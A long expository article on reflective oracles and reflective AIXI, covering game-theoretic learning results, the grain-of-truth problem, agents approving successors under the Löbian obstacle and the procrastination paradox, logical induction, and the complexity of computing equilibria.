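A program with the oracle can carry out reflective AIXI's policy, so an environment can include that program. For example, an environment could let a second reflective AIXI choose a move at each step and reward the first agent based on both moves. The second agent may have a different prior or different rewards, or it may act at random one time in a hundred. As long as a program with the oracle can carry out the second agent's policy, the environment is in the class and has positive prior weight. The first agent may still play poorly, because it may never try the actions that would correct a mistaken belief.

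Reflective AIXI keeps the "Cartesian barrier" described in LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI*. Only observations and actions can cross between the agent and its environment. A hypothesis may contain an exact copy of the agent's program, but the agent's own decision-making is still outside the hypothesis. The agent's action enters as an input, so choosing an action gives the agent no evidence about what the copy will do.

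The barrier also matters when the environment can damage the agent. Suppose α gives a reward of 0.8 until the agent first takes β. The first β gives 1, and after that α gives 1 and β gives 0. But taking β also breaks the agent's hardware, so that it can only output β from then on. If reward weights halve at each step, expectimax gives β a value of 1, because it calculates future rewards as if the agent will switch to α afterwards. The agent actually receives 1 once and then nothing, for a value of 0.5, while always taking α would have had a value of 0.8.

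The class also contains an environment in which neither action gives any reward after the first β, and this environment gives β the correct value of 0.5. But the two environments make the same predictions until the agent takes β, so its choice depends on which one has more weight in its prior. Even afterwards, the agent cannot learn which is right, because it never takes α again.

Later researchers have tried to include the agent's actions in the model. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant of AIXI that treats actions and percepts as a single sequence drawn from a universal distribution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies reflective oracles to hypotheses about whole universes, which generate both the agent's actions and its percepts.

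## Learning to play against other reflective agents

Reflective AIXI can include other agents like itself among its hypotheses, but this doesn't guarantee that it learns to play well against them. Game theorists have studied this kind of learning since the early 1990s, in repeated games where players don't know each other's strategies at the start.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and starts with a prior over its opponents' strategies. It updates this prior by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer say that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the opponents actually use. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the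 players eventually predict future play accurately, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Because of dominance, even a very small grain of truth is enough. A prior probability of 1/1000 for the opponent's strategy limits the total extra log loss to about 10 bits. Large forecasting errors must therefore become rare, and each player eventually chooses a best response to nearly correct forecasts. The players may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes.

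The condition is hard to meet because each opponent's strategy is itself a best response to that opponent's beliefs. If all players have priors over some class of strategies, the class must also contain the best responses to those priors. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), the class usually lacks the opponent's best strategy, and adding it creates a new best strategy that is also missing. The grain of truth problem is to find a large, interesting class for which this doesn't happen.

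A class that contains one equilibrium strategy for each player works, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability. The computable strategies are countable, but a best response to a prior over all of them is generally not computable.

### A small class that works, and how Tit for Tat breaks it

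Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each step has half the weight of the step before. The strategy "cooperate until time t" starts by cooperating and switches to permanent defection at step t, or earlier if the opponent defects. The class contains one such strategy for each t, and one with no time limit.

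A player who expects an opponent from this class only has to decide when to defect first. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Until then, the player sees only cooperation. The best plan under any prior is therefore to cooperate until some time t unless the opponent defects first, and this plan is in the class.

For example, suppose a player is certain that the opponent will start defecting at step 10. Defecting at step 9 gains 0.4, because the player gets 1 instead of 0.6. Starting at step 8 would gain the 0.4 one step earlier but lose 0.9 at step 9, which counts as 0.45 at half weight. The best plan is therefore to start defecting at step 9. Leike and colleagues explain that two Bayesian players with priors over this class either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

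Another possible opponent is Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move. With these payoffs, the best response to Tit for Tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. The player gets 1 for defecting, then 0 for cooperating while Tit for Tat retaliates, after which Tit for Tat cooperates again. The value of this plan is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, compared with 0.6 for always cooperating and 0.55 for always defecting.

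No strategy in the enlarged class behaves this way. The original strategies never return to cooperation after they start defecting, and Tit for Tat doesn't defect first. So a player who is almost certain of facing Tit for Tat uses a strategy that has zero probability under the opponent's prior. We could add the alternating strategy too, but then the class would also need the best responses to beliefs that include it.

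### The reflective class contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the agents the same reflective oracle. For each agent, the rules of the game and the other agents together form a single environment, which Leike and colleagues call the agent's subjective environment. This environment takes the agent's action, determines the other agents' actions, applies the rules, and returns only what the agent is allowed to see. In a card game, for example, it averages over the hands the other players might hold, given what the agent has seen.

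If the rules are computable and the other agents' policies are computable with the oracle, then the agent's subjective environment is also computable with the oracle, so it has positive weight in the agent's prior. As with reflective AIXI, a program with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy for that prior. A second agent that meets this one therefore also has a subjective environment with positive weight in its prior.

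Best responses are therefore also in the class. The class contains Tit for Tat, the strategy that alternates against it, and every other computable policy. It also contains Bayesian agents with different priors, and any modified version of them that a program with the oracle can produce.

### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

In 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar published results suggesting that no large class could solve the problem. As Wyeth and colleagues summarize them, they concern repeated games such as Matching Pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and a player who knows the opponent's move can do better than one who must commit first. In these games, no class of strategies has all of the following properties:

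- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the class is closed under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Purity: for every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

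We can see the conflict in Matching Pennies, where player A wins if the coins match. If the class contains an exact best response π for A, then by purity it also contains a deterministic strategy π′ that takes only actions π might take. Since π randomizes only between equally good actions, π′ is also a best response. By symmetry, player B can use a strategy that always shows the opposite of what π′ shows, so A loses every round. But by learnability, A learns to predict B's moves and could win by matching them, so π′ can't be a best response.

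Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class lacks purity. They list all programs with access to the oracle as T₁, T₂, …, and define a strategy π. At step t, π queries the oracle about whether T_t, given the history so far, plays heads with probability above 1/2. It then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. If T_t is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain, so π never makes the move that T_t makes at step t. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore makes some move to which π gives probability zero. Since π is also a program with access to the oracle, it is on the list, say as T_n. At step n it queries the oracle about its own move and does the opposite, like the liar program, so it plays heads with probability 1/2.

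The reflective class has the other three properties but not purity, so some best responses in the class have to randomize, as reflective AIXI's policy does at ties.

### Foster and Young's random payoffs

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) places no restriction on the players' priors or patience and allows any learning rule that relies only on observed moves. Before a game such as Matching Pennies begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution, and each player learns only its own payoffs. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play fails to come close to equilibrium. This happens even though the standard for learning to predict allows occasional bad forecasts and only requires the average squared error to approach zero.

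The argument is simplest for players who care only about the next reward. Suppose A gets 1 + ω if both coins show heads, 1 if both show tails, and 0 otherwise. If A thinks B will show heads with probability q, heads is worth q(1 + ω) and tails is worth 1 − q. These are equal only if

ω = (1 − 2q)/q.

A's forecast q depends on the moves so far, and there are only countably many finite sequences of moves, so ties are possible for only countably many values of ω. A continuous distribution gives any countable set probability zero. So with probability one, A and B each always have a strictly better side and show it with certainty, and two deterministic players of Matching Pennies cannot both predict correctly.

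Patient players are harder to analyze because a move also affects later play. Foster and Young show that accurate prediction would force both players to randomize for many steps in a row. This again requires exact ties, which almost no payoffs allow.

These players can still appear to an outside observer to be in equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, if each player responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach the equilibrium, even though the players don't learn to predict each other's next moves.

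Wyeth and colleagues reply that the reflective class is countable, so it doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can influence the players' exact forecasts enough to create ties. Foster and Young's theorem still holds but doesn't apply here, because for any given oracle, programs can compute only countably many payoffs, and a continuous random draw almost never produces one of them.

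We could instead choose the oracle after the payoffs, since any real number is computable with some reflective oracle. But the choice of oracle could then make each player's forecasts depend on the opponent's private payoffs, which Foster and Young assume cannot happen.

### Agents that know each other's policies

The results reflective agents achieve depend on what they know at the start. The table covers three cases. In it, an ε-best response is a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible.

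| What the agents know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and all policies | Optimal policy | Subgame perfect equilibrium from the first step |
| A repeated game, but not the other policies | Best response to Bayesian beliefs | Play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the other policies | Thompson sampling | The probability that each policy is an ε-best response approaches 1 |

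When agents know each other's policies, the equilibrium result for single decisions extends to games that last forever. The policies again depend on each other in a circle, but Kleene's recursion theorem allows such circular definitions. Each agent's program gets the other agents' action probabilities from the oracle instead of running their programs, so it always halts.

The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every agent's policy is optimal after every possible history. An ordinary Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that would be irrational to carry out, such as destroying both players' rewards if the other refuses a demand. Agents with the oracle don't make such threats, because their policies are also optimal after a refusal. With a limit-computable oracle, every computable game has a limit-computable subgame perfect equilibrium.

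### Bayesian players in a known game

In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, the players know the rules and their own payoffs but must learn each other's policies. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if each player has a dominant prior over the reflective class of policies, then for every ε > 0, play almost surely comes to resemble that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

We can see why in Matching Pennies if we assume that both players care only about the next reward and that each gives the other's policy a prior weight of at least 2^(−300). A player whose forecast differs from 1/2 shows one side with certainty.

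- If both forecasts differ from 1/2, at least one player gave the other's actual move a probability below 1/2. Otherwise both players would have won.
- If only one player's forecast differs from 1/2, that player's move is certain, but the other player gave it a probability of only 1/2.

In both cases, one player loses at least one bit more than someone who knew the opponent's policy would. By dominance, each player's expected total disadvantage is at most 300 bits, so on average at least one forecast differs from 1/2 at no more than 600 steps. At all other steps, both players are indifferent and the oracle randomizes. Its answers must approach fair coin tosses, because otherwise the players' total disadvantage would still grow without limit.

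Wyeth and colleagues find this result particularly surprising because Bayesian players never have a reason to prefer randomizing. The theorem also doesn't require the players to expect equilibrium play at the start. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent has often played rock may sensibly play paper.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, they may end up cooperating or defecting, depending on their priors and the oracle.

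### How Bayesian players fail in an unknown game

If the players also have to learn the rules, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents who play Matching Pennies without knowing the game or that another player exists. Agent 1, who wins if the coins match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails forever, while agent 2 always shows heads. Their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. Either could win every round by changing its policy, agent 1 by always showing heads or agent 2 by repeating tails, tails, heads.

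They keep to these sequences because of their priors, which an earlier paper by Leike and Hutter calls dogmatic. A dogmatic prior gives very high probability to environments in which the agent never receives reward again once it deviates from a particular policy. To construct one for agent 2, we can start with the ordinary mixture ξ and define a punishing version that makes the same predictions as ξ while the agent shows heads, but gives reward 0 forever after the first tails. The dogmatic prior gives the punishing version a weight of, say, 99%, and ξ a weight of 1%.

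As long as agent 2 shows heads, the two parts make identical predictions, so their weights never change. The agent values showing tails at no more than 0.01 and has learned that always showing heads earns about 1/3, so it never tries tails. The punishing version must have enough weight for the agent to value tails below heads at every step, including early ones. Leike and colleagues show that a suitable weight exists for each agent.

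Both agents are rational given their beliefs and give positive probability to the true environment. They don't discover their mistake because only actions they don't take would provide evidence against it. Someone who knew the rules of Matching Pennies could not hold agent 2's belief, because tossing a fair coin wins half the time against any opponent. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement, Bayes-optimal policies generally don't converge to a Nash equilibrium. That is true of unknown games, but not of the known repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer studied.

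### Thompson sampling

Agents can avoid this trap by exploring more than a Bayesian agent would. One way to do this is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent picks an environment at random, with probability equal to the weight it currently assigns to that environment. It follows an optimal policy for that environment for a while, then updates its weights and picks again.

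The agent follows each draw long enough to cover all but a fraction ε of the remaining reward weight. If the weights halve at each step and ε is 0.01, this takes seven steps. A plan that yields reward only after several steps therefore has time to work. The fraction ε shrinks towards zero over time, so with these weights the agent follows later draws for longer.

If agent 2 uses Thompson sampling with its dogmatic prior, each draw has a 1% chance of selecting an environment from the ordinary mixture, and in some of these environments the best policy is to show tails. If the agent shows tails and later receives a reward of 1, it can rule out the punishing version, in which it would have received no further reward. A Bayesian agent with the same beliefs would never have tried tails.

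Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in a separate paper that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that in every environment in the class, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value from that point on converges to zero. Large gaps therefore become unlikely. For example, if the expected gap is 0.001, the probability of a gap of at least 0.05 is at most 2%.

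When agents share a world, the optimal value in an agent's subjective environment is the value of a best response to the others. If all the agents use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for every ε > 0, the probability that they are in an ε-Nash equilibrium converges to 1. The game doesn't have to consist of repeated rounds, and the agents don't need to know that other agents exist. With a limit-computable oracle, there are limit-computable policies that converge in this way in every computable game.

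This equilibrium need not be subgame perfect, because the agents may never learn what would happen after moves they don't make. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable when the game is unknown. Past losses also don't affect asymptotic optimality. If an agent explores an action that permanently destroys most of its future reward, the best possible value falls too, so the agent can still be asymptotically optimal. A Bayesian agent might have avoided that action. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

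### Corrections to the 2016 solution

Leike and Taylor, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later worked with Wyeth and Hutter on a revision. In it, Wyeth and colleagues write that the original "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and treated convergence in known repeated games as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. But that theorem requires each player to have independent beliefs about each opponent's strategy, while the 2016 agents had a mixture over whole environments. The 2016 paper neither constructed the required class of strategies nor proved that the theorem applied to it.

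The 2016 paper also said that every agent must know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this isn't necessary. A player's beliefs must allow for the strategies the others actually use, but the player doesn't need to know why they use them.

The revision defines the class of all policies that programs with the oracle can carry out. It constructs a policy ζ in this class that dominates every other member, using the same kind of self-referential program as reflective Solomonoff induction. Each player models every opponent as ζ. Combined with the known rules, these models give an environment whose probabilities a program can estimate with the oracle, so the player has a best response in the class. Since ζ dominates that best response too, the other players do not rule it out. Every event with positive probability in actual play therefore has positive probability under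 each player's beliefs, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires.

Wyeth and colleagues also restrict the priors that Thompson sampling can use. The weights 2^(−K) add up to less than 1, which the 2016 paper said was unimportant. With these weights, an agent using Thompson sampling may fail to draw any environment, and then its policy is undefined. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the completed weights might not add up to 1. The revised theorem therefore requires weights that add up to 1 and that a program can compute to any chosen precision.

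Wyeth says in a forum post, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, that the revision adds some new results but mostly spells out definitions and algorithms that the 2016 paper left implicit. No journal had published the revision when he wrote the post.

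## Judging successors

An agent that can write programs can write its own successor, which might run on better hardware or have information the agent lacks. Before handing over control, the agent has to judge whether the successor will choose well, even though the successor reasons as powerfully as the agent. Agents that act only on proofs often cannot approve even an exact copy of themselves. An agent with a reflective oracle can do so with a single query, but an infinite sequence of such agents can leave a task undone forever.

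### Agents that act only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback policy, which supplies a safe default such as doing nothing. Another component, the suggester, can propose a different action, but it must include a formal proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof in a fixed theory T, such as ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. The suggester does not need to be reliable, because the agent does at least as well as its fallback as long as T's theorems are true.

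Suppose the proposed action is to create a successor of the same design, which checks proofs in the same theory, T. The agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the successor's fallback. It doesn't know what the successor will do, only that the successor will have a proof in T for any action other than the fallback. T would therefore have to prove many statements of the form "if T proves φ, then φ is true".

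By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T proves φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves ψ, then T also proves that it proves ψ, and combining the two gives a proof of φ. T can prove this too, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ". If T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ", it follows that T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. T therefore proves ψ, and hence φ.

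A theory that trusted itself about every action would thus prove that every action, however bad, is at least as good as the successor's fallback. If φ is "0 = 1", the theory would prove a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that they met it while studying "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents. The difficulty also affects less formal kinds of trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences.

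One way around the obstacle is to use a weaker theory for each successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory add the assumption that the one before it is trustworthy. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it is using T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

Fallenstein and Soares find a further problem in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed self-improving program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. Carrying on means continuing to use its present theory, which it can't prove consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could use it to justify any later rewrite, including a switch to the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

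### One query in place of a proof

For an agent with a reflective oracle, a successor is one more program in the environment, so the agent can judge it with the same comparison machine it uses for any other decision between two actions.

Suppose an agent will face one of two situations with equal probability. In the first, option x gives utility 0.9 and option y gives 0.2. In the second, x gives 0.1 and y gives 0.7. The agent can't tell which situation it is in, so its best choice is x, which gives 0.5 on average. It could instead build a successor that will see the situation before choosing, but building it lowers utility by 0.1. If the successor has the same goal and the same oracle, it picks the better option each time, which gives an average of 0.8, or 0.7 after subtracting the 0.1.

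The comparison machine picks a situation at random and runs the successor's program, which makes one query about its own two options. The machine outputs 1 with probability

(0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6,

so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent builds the successor. The agent doesn't need to prove that the successor reasons correctly, because the comparison uses what the successor actually does.

The same query detects bad successors. If the successor wanted the lowest payoff, it would earn 0.15 on average, or 0.05 after the cost. The probability would fall to 0.275, so the agent would reject the successor. A successor that has the right goal but makes the wrong choice one time in ten is worth 0.635 after the cost, so the agent would still build it.

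The successor has to be part of the world program for this to work. Fallenstein and Soares point out that AIXI assumes its future versions will maximize expected utility. Reflective AIXI's planning formula includes the same assumption, which is why the agent overvalued the action that broke its hardware. A world program that ran the damaged agent would have given that action its correct value.

A proof-based agent has to establish that its successor's theory is sound, while the definition of a reflective oracle guarantees that its answers are true. In a sense, the oracle only hides this obstacle, but a theory cannot consistently have the corresponding guarantee about itself. Löb's theorem, which answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin, shows that a sentence equivalent to its own provability is always provable. The closest counterpart for oracles is the truth-teller, a program that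 outputs the oracle's answer about that same program, for which 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent. Trusting the oracle therefore doesn't force a conclusion, but it can leave the conclusion open.

### An endless line of agents that defer

This freedom can make every agent in a line rely on a later one. Suppose agents 1, 2, 3, … act in turn, and each may press a button. They all want someone to press it but don't care when. Let Bₙ be a machine that runs agent n, then agent n + 1, and so on. It outputs 1 as soon as an agent presses, and runs forever if none does. Agent n asks the oracle whether Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability above 0, and presses only if the answer is 0.

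If the oracle always answers 1, every agent defers and every Bₙ runs forever. The probabilities of output 1 and output 0 are then both zero, so neither reflectivity condition applies. The oracle can therefore answer at every step that someone will press the button later, without violating reflectivity, even though nobody ever does.

In other solutions, one agent may press, but never more than one. For example, if the oracle sometimes answered 0 about B₉, agent 8 would sometimes press. B₅ would then have a positive chance of outputting 1, so the oracle would always have to answer 1 about B₅, and agent 4 would always defer. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of agents. Even if one agent does press, all the agents after it defer in expectation of another press, and none of them ever presses.

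Bₙ can run forever, but the same problem arises in a version where every program halts. In this version, Bₙ runs only agent n and outputs 1 if the agent presses. If the agent defers, Bₙ samples its output from the oracle's forecast for Bₙ₊₁, using the short procedure that needs two queries on average. Let bₙ be the probability that Bₙ outputs 1.

The agents can now use the ordinary comparison machine. Pressing has utility 1, and deferring has expected utility bₙ₊₁, so agent n's machine outputs 1 with probability

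(1 − bₙ₊₁ + 1)/2 = 1 − bₙ₊₁/2.

If bₙ₊₁ is below 1, the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so agent n must press and bₙ is 1. If bₙ₊₁ is 1, bₙ is also 1, whether or not agent n presses. Every bₙ is therefore 1, so all the comparison machines output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer 0 about all of them.

Nobody presses in this solution, yet every program halts and every answer about a program is true. Each agent also maximizes expected utility according to its world program. The mistake is in the world programs, which replace the rest of the line with a forecast. Each forecast only has to agree with the next one, so the forecasts can all be consistent even if no agent ever presses. A line with a last agent doesn't have this problem, because the last agent gets nothing by deferring and must press.

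### How discounting forces someone to press

Suppose the payoff depends on who presses first. It is 0.2 if agent 1 does, 0.4 if agent 2 does and 0.8 if agent 3 does, and it then halves with each further agent. If nobody presses, the payoff is 0. The agents now have a reason to wait, but only until agent 3's turn.

Agent 3's comparison machine works like reflective AIXI's. It outputs 1 if a random number between 0 and 1 is below

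(0.8 − v + 1)/2,

where v is the payoff if agent 3 defers. To find v, the machine runs agents 4, 5, 6, … in order. If agents 4 to 13 all defer, v can be at most about 0.0004, so the formula lies between 0.8998 and 0.9. The range shrinks to nothing as more agents defer, so the machine halts with probability 1 even if nobody ever presses.

If everyone deferred, the machine would output 1 with probability 0.9. The oracle would then have to answer 1, and agent 3 would press, so this is no longer a solution. There is only one solution. Agent 3 can get at most 0.4 by deferring, so it always presses. Agents 1 and 2 defer because 0.8 is more than they could get by pressing.

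If every press were worth 1 instead, the machine could never narrow down v, because v could still be 0 or 1 however many agents had deferred. The formula's value could therefore be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. If nobody ever pressed, the machine would output 1 when its random number was below 1/2 and otherwise run forever. The oracle could then answer 0, and everyone would defer.

Discounting works here because a program can calculate how much payoff remains, and this amount shrinks to zero. Leike and colleagues could compute reflective AIXI's values for the same reason. Discounting also protects agents that rely on forecasts from errors far ahead. If each agent's forecast halves the effect of an error in the next agent's forecast, an error ten agents ahead changes the first forecast by less than 0.001.

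Such discounting restricts what agents can value. It implies that a flourishing civilization that survives for a long enough but finite time has almost the same total value as one that survives forever. Someone who cares equally about all future times would reject this.

### The paradox in systems of proof

Yudkowsky described the original procrastination paradox in 2013, for agents that use proofs. Fallenstein and Soares present it as an argument an agent might make before deciding whether to press the button. If it doesn't press now, then at the next step it will either press or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent concludes that it can safely wait. At the next step it is in the same situation, and it waits again.

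An agent whose theory trusts itself can turn this argument into a proof, so it defers. An agent that uses ZFC can't complete the proof, so it presses the button instead. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox. A method for trusting successors has to avoid both the paradox and the obstacle. With reflective oracles, the first agent can defer but doesn't have to, because some oracles make it press.

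Using a different theory for each agent doesn't remove the paradox if each theory trusts the next about everything. Agent n can then prove that agent n + 1 will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Since agent n trusts that proof, it defers, and so does every other agent. Every theory then proves that someone will press the button, but no one does.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of true theories in which each trusts the next about a limited class of statements. Statements in this class have the form "this condition holds at every time t", where a program can check the condition for any given t. One such condition is "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". The statement that someone will eventually press the button is not in the class, because no finite amount of waiting could refute it. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of discounted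 reward can be put in the required form if a program can compute the rewards and weights exactly as fractions. Discounting therefore helps proof-based agents for much the same reason that it helps agents with an oracle.

Probabilities alone do not solve the problem. In 2014, Fallenstein found almost the same paradox in the probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues, from which reflective oracles developed. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent but put tasks off forever. Agents with a reflective oracle and no discounting can behave like the second kind.

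### What the approval depends on

Like the players in the coordination game, the agent and its successor must share an oracle. A successor that also had a halting oracle could make choices that the agent's oracle can't predict. The agent can therefore approve a successor that knows more than it does, but the result doesn't cover one that can answer harder questions. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, has the more ambitious goal of reasoning reliably about future versions far more intelligent than the current agent.

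The agent also has to know the successor's code or have a reasonable prior over it. In the example with two situations, suppose the agent is unsure whether the successor's goal is to maximize the payoff or minimize it. The agent builds the successor if it assigns a probability above about 0.69 to the right goal. The oracle calculates the consequences of this probability but can't correct it. Evidence that the successor has the wrong goal may come too late if the agent has already handed over control.

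Finally, the oracle compares expected utilities exactly, which no bounded agent can do. A bounded agent usually can't run a successor that will think for longer than it can, so it needs some general reason to expect the successor to choose well. It must then judge whether the successor's reasoning is sound, which an agent with the oracle can avoid. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that accept a modification only after verifying it, and concludes that self-reference leaves a gap that a better measure of success can't close by itself. Closing it requires restrictions on the computation, such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals.

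## What the idealisation leaves out, and computable replacements

An agent with a reflective oracle may be unsure which world it lives in, but it is never unsure what a known program does. If the program always halts, the agent can find the probability of each output to any precision. Real reasoners lack the time for this, and as far as anyone knows, the laws of their world don't depend on an oracle. The theory also assumes that the agent knows what each of its actions would cause.

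### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

Suppose a program computes the digit of π in position 10^50 and outputs 1 if that digit is 7. A reflective oracle's answers show whether the probability of output 1 is 0 or 1. Someone with an hour to think should probably say 1/10. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and anyone certain of the axioms must assign probability 1 to the correct digit. Uncertainty about what follows from known facts is called logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* lists it among the open problems for agents that are part of their world.

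*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes an ordinary program that handles such questions. Each day, the program sets prices between 0 and 1 for a finite list of logical sentences, and the price of a sentence serves as its probability. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A separate process slowly proves theorems, which settle some of the bets. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A trader runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on day n never exceeds some fixed power of n. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

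To find the prices, the program adds up the orders of all such traders, giving each a limited budget. Suppose the combined order for one sentence is to buy 0.6 − x shares at price x, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.6, this order is zero, so the combined trader can't gain. An order may depend on many prices but must change continuously with them, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. Approximate prices are enough, so on day n the program searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n). The total gain therefore never exceeds 1.

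A logical inductor is computable because its prices only need to be approximate, whereas a reflective oracle has to answer with certainty however close a probability is to the threshold.

As the days pass, the price of each sentence converges, and the limits form a consistent probability distribution in which every theorem has probability 1. No program can compute these limits in general, so for any fixed question, a logical inductor has the same weakness as the search program that converges to a reflective oracle. It does better on a sequence of new questions. If an efficient program writes down one theorem a day, the price of day n's theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even when the theorem's shortest proof is too long to find by then. If no efficient method can find a pattern in a chosen sequence of digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 1/10.

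### What a logical inductor believes about itself

Sentences can also refer to the market's prices. For each day n, take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 0.3. At a price of 0.2 the sentence is true, and a buyer gains 0.8. At 0.4 it is false, and a seller gains 0.4. If either kind of mispricing kept happening, a trader could make unlimited profits, so the price must approach 0.3. A trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so no trader can buy at every price below 0.3 and sell at every price from 0.3 upwards. This restriction serves the same purpose as the oracle's freedom to randomize at the threshold.

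For large n, an inductor's price for a sentence on day n is close to the price it expects to set on a much later day, such as day 2^n. Conditional on that later price being above 0.9 (with the cutoff slightly blurred), it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 0.9. It therefore trusts its later beliefs approximately, whereas Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from fully trusting its own proofs.

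Suppose two players use the same inductor to play Matching Pennies once a day. A, who wins if the coins match, shows heads when the price of "B shows heads today" is above 1/2. B shows heads when the price of "A shows heads today" is below 1/2. If the price of B's heads were above 0.51 on infinitely many days, A would show heads on those days, and traders would drive the price of A's heads towards 1. B would then show tails, and traders would drive the price of B's heads towards 0 on the same days, which contradicts its being above 0.51. The same reasoning rules out the other ways either price could keep straying from 1/2, so both prices approach 1/2, the probability of heads for each player in the equilibrium.

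Yet the players are not in an exact equilibrium on any day. Both are deterministic programs, so one of them is certain to lose and would have gained by switching. A price near 1/2 means only that no efficient trader can reliably predict the loser, though a slower program could do so by running both players. Players who toss coins could come closer to equilibrium, but the market only has to approach the equilibrium probabilities and need not reach them.

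The definition of a logical inductor also guarantees nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if the prices on finitely many days are replaced with arbitrary ones. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that the leading proposals for assigning probabilities to computations take exponential time, although they can outperform every polynomial-time method.

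### The cost of finding an equilibrium

The search program of Leike and colleagues converges to a reflective oracle, with no bound on how long that takes. Answering a finite set of queries can also be hard, because the answers correspond to an equilibrium of a finite game. Finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class that Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994.

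A typical PPAD problem concerns a huge network of one-way links. Each point has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. We know where one path starts and have to find the end of some path. An end must exist, because the network is finite and a path can't return to a point it has already visited. We are given the network only as a small program that takes a point and returns its neighbors. If the points have 100-bit labels, there can be about 10^30 of them, and following the path link by link may take almost as many steps. Nobody has found a method that is always fast, or proved that there is none.

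In the mid-2000s, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding equilibria to high precision is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two players. In 2015, Rubinstein showed that the problem stays PPAD-complete for some fixed error, even when each of many players has only two actions and interacts with three others.

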